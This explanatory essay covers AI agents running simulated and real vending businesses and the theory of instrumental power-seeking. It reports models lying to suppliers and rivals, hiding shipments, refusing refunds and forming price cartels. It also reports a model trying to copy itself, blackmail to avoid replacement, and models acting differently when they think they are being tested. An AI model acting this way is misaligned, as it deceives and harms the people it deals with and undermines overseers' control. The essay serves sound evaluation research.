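The models were more erratic than their average results suggest. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed an expected delivery had already arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, the model tried to report this to the FBI. On average, every model stopped selling before its runs ended. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point at which the model's working memory filled up, so a larger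 memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

In its most profitable run, Claude reinvested mostly in a growing stock of goods, which helps only until the vending machine is full. It ordered new products when the machine ran low, even though it already had stock in storage.

### Scores in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year, so it has to stop restocking shortly before the deadline and sell its remaining stock, much as the paperclip maker has to switch from building machines to making paperclips.

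By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had made $8,018. The long stalls of 2025 are no longer typical of the best models, which now work at a steady rate all year and find suppliers with good prices. Weaker models still made basic commercial mistakes. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business, and bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

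Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's summary of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*. Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. The record balance has risen by about $822 a month. At that pace it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000, but it is hard to judge from the results so far whether growth will stay linear. Elon Musk's Grok models went from $35 to more than $10,000 in four releases.

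### Profit without compounding

Astra's balance grew 31-fold in a year. If the growth had been exponential, the money would have doubled every 74 days. But the agent has only one machine, and once it is full of popular products, extra cash cannot increase sales. Steady earnings of $41 a day would produce the same final balance. At that rate, the first doubling takes 12 days and the last takes about half the year.

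Vending-Bench doesn't let the agent buy more machines, so the number of machines can't grow exponentially. If the agent could buy them for $5,000 each, including stock and an equally good location, each machine would earn enough to buy another in 122 days. If the agent immediately reinvested all profits in new machines, their number would double every 84 days and reach about 20 within a year.

The simulation still provides estimates of what an agent earns and what it costs to run, which are two terms in the growth formula for self-funding agents. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the fees for using each model for a simulated year.

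| Model | Average profit per month | Model fees per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,251 | $68 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $1,161 | $9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $728 | $40 |

The agent in the earlier invented example had only $200 a month left after rent. If real profits matched those in the table, the margin would be much safer. But the published rules list no wages for restocking. Paying someone $20 an hour for three hours a week would cost $3,120 a year, more than a fifth of GPT-6 Sol's profit.

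*AutoVend* (2026) comes closer to simulating a growing business. Its agents manage a network of machines that share a warehouse, and every restock requires a paid site visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that manages stock by fixed rules. An agent that can run one machine well may therefore waste much of the benefit of a second or third.

Competition between agents can also wipe out the profits that would pay for growth. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), firms run by language models undercut one another until the market collapsed. Larger models were not reliably better at avoiding this. After targeted training, a nine-billion-parameter model did better than every larger model in the study, which suggests that the price wars come from behavior that training can correct. The simulated firms sold undifferentiated goods, so they had little to compete on except price.

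### Why most goals might favour resources

The vending agents try to make as much money as possible because they are instructed to. An older concern is that agents with quite different goals would also gather resources. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently advanced AI would do so unless its designers took steps to prevent it, because matter, energy and computing help with almost any goal. Even a chess program could use more computers to find better moves. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with many different final goals would share some intermediate ones.

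Bostrom argues that even an AI with a limited goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, could keep using resources to recount them, because it could never be completely certain of the total. Whether it would do so depends on how it values tiny gains in certainty. If one count leaves a 1% chance of error and each further count cuts that a hundredfold, the second count is worth about 1% of the goal and the third about 0.01%. Even a small penalty per count would soon make the AI stop. A limited goal is therefore much safer if the AI is also penalized for using resources.

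### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of the argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A simple illustration is an agent that can turn left and get outcome A, or turn right and then choose between B and C. The three outcomes take the values 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order.

| Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best first move |
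|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Right is best in four of the six cases because it leads to two of the three outcomes. If it led to nine outcomes and left still led to one, right would be best 90% of the time. The general theorem is roughly that a choice is optimal for most goals if it offers everything another choice does, or an exact equivalent, and more. Money and machines often give an agent more options, so a tendency to keep options open often looks like a tendency to gather resources.

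The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly how its world works and always chooses optimally. A 2022 follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the second assumption. Both results give every rearrangement of a goal equal weight, but developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, so training could make resource gathering more or less common than it is among those rearrangements.

Like the paperclip maker, an agent close to its deadline does better by pursuing its goal than by gathering more resources, even though more resources would give it more options. The argument therefore applies better to long, open-ended projects than to short tasks.

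### What philosophers dispute

J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found some bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep the agent's desires the same, or offer more choices later. He found no similar bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these biases give at best weak support for the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

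David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) argues that the leading theorems do not establish that AI agents are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity. In the example above, an agent that turns right gains one extra option, which is very different from taking resources away from people who will resist.

Both objections are strong against the view that almost any AI would be dangerous whatever its goal. They matter less when someone deliberately gives an agent an open-ended goal. Operators of a business agent may well ask it to make as much money as it can, and predicting that it will try to get more money doesn't require a theorem about random goals.

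### Tasks with a limit

A more direct test is to give a model a limited need and check whether it stops once the need is met. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and colleagues, 2025) did this with simple text simulations. In some, the model had to keep a quantity close to a target, as a body regulates its temperature, and in others it had to balance several needs. The models often started well, then began to maximise one quantity regardless of the target or the other needs. Once this happened, they usually didn't recover.

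This looks like the single-minded maximising that people fear, but there are less alarming explanations. Language models tend to continue patterns, so a model that has chosen a few rising numbers may keep raising them. Researchers could test this by deleting the record of past moves while leaving the simulated quantities unchanged. If the model then returned to its target, the pattern of past moves probably caused the behaviour. The vending agents broke down in a similar way after weeks of competent work, but some of them then did nothing, so failure over a long run is not always a drift towards gathering more.

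*SimulCost* (2026) found related behaviour in models that choose settings for physics simulations. Some models kept searching after reaching an acceptable result, although the instructions said that every attempt added to the total computation. Others chose far more precision than the task required. But some stopped too early and missed solutions that needed less computation. These mixed errors suggest that the models were bad at judging when a result was good enough, and they give little support to the idea of a general drive to use more resources.

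*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests for instrumental goals more directly and reports cases in which a model tasked with making money tried to copy itself. A short scenario can bring out an idea that the model would never carry through in a longer task, so these cases are better evidence of what a model may consider than of what it would do.

Factorio would suit a longer test. Hopkins and colleagues suggest using it to measure how agents balance gathering resources, expanding their territory and defending it. Lab-play already has limited targets. Researchers could give the agent a large supply of spare machines, let it continue after it reached 16 items a minute, and count how many more machines it installed.

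### Lies, cartels and dependent customers

Vending-Bench can show what an agent does to get more money, but not whether it gathers more than its task needs, because the task has no upper limit. In a multiplayer version, the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. The table gives each model's average balance in the single-player version and the conduct that Andon Labs reports from either version.

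| Model | Balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |

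Some of the lies were deliberate. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

The clearest case of an agent seeking control is in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Although the agent cannot buy a second vending machine, it can profit from a rival's. The theory of instrumental goals would predict this plan, but it is also a common business strategy that the model could have copied from its training data.

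High scores do not require this behaviour, since Astra made the most money and never lied. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that among the Claude models, better conduct came with a lower score. Both results can be true if dishonesty helps a given model, but helps less than being better at the job. Andon Labs could measure how much dishonesty helps by running the same model with and without an instruction to be honest.

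The agent's instructions could also explain its behavior, since they say it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. An agent that refuses refunds may be following them too literally, with no wider interest in money. A version of the simulation that gave no credit for anything above $5,000 would help to show whether the agent keeps lying and accumulating money after it has enough.

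### Simulated money and real shops

An agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently outside it. In the simulation, it might lie more freely because it sees the suppliers as characters in a game, or behave better because it expects somebody to read the results. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. The difference is large enough that an agent's good behaviour in an obvious simulation is only weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere, although the comparison does not prove that recognising the test caused the difference.

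It is becoming harder to keep models from recognising that they are in a simulation. Futurism reports that Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told Sky News that models used to seem confused and often did not realise they were AIs, but now have "a pretty good grasp on their situation". Test designers can make suppliers and customers more realistic, but a simulated year that passes in a few hours will always contain clues.

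Real shops have been less profitable. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* let Claude run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices with $1,000. It bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) says Anthropic's earlier shop also failed to make a profit at first, because mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. Its results improved after Anthropic introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and additional roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped most.

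Simulated customers' purchases depend on prices, the weather and the day of the week, while real customers also tried to talk the agent into giving things away. An agent that makes high profits in a simulation can plan, negotiate and keep records for a long time, but it would probably earn less from customers who try to manipulate it. A fair comparison would run the same model, with the same instructions and starting money, in both a simulation and a real shop.
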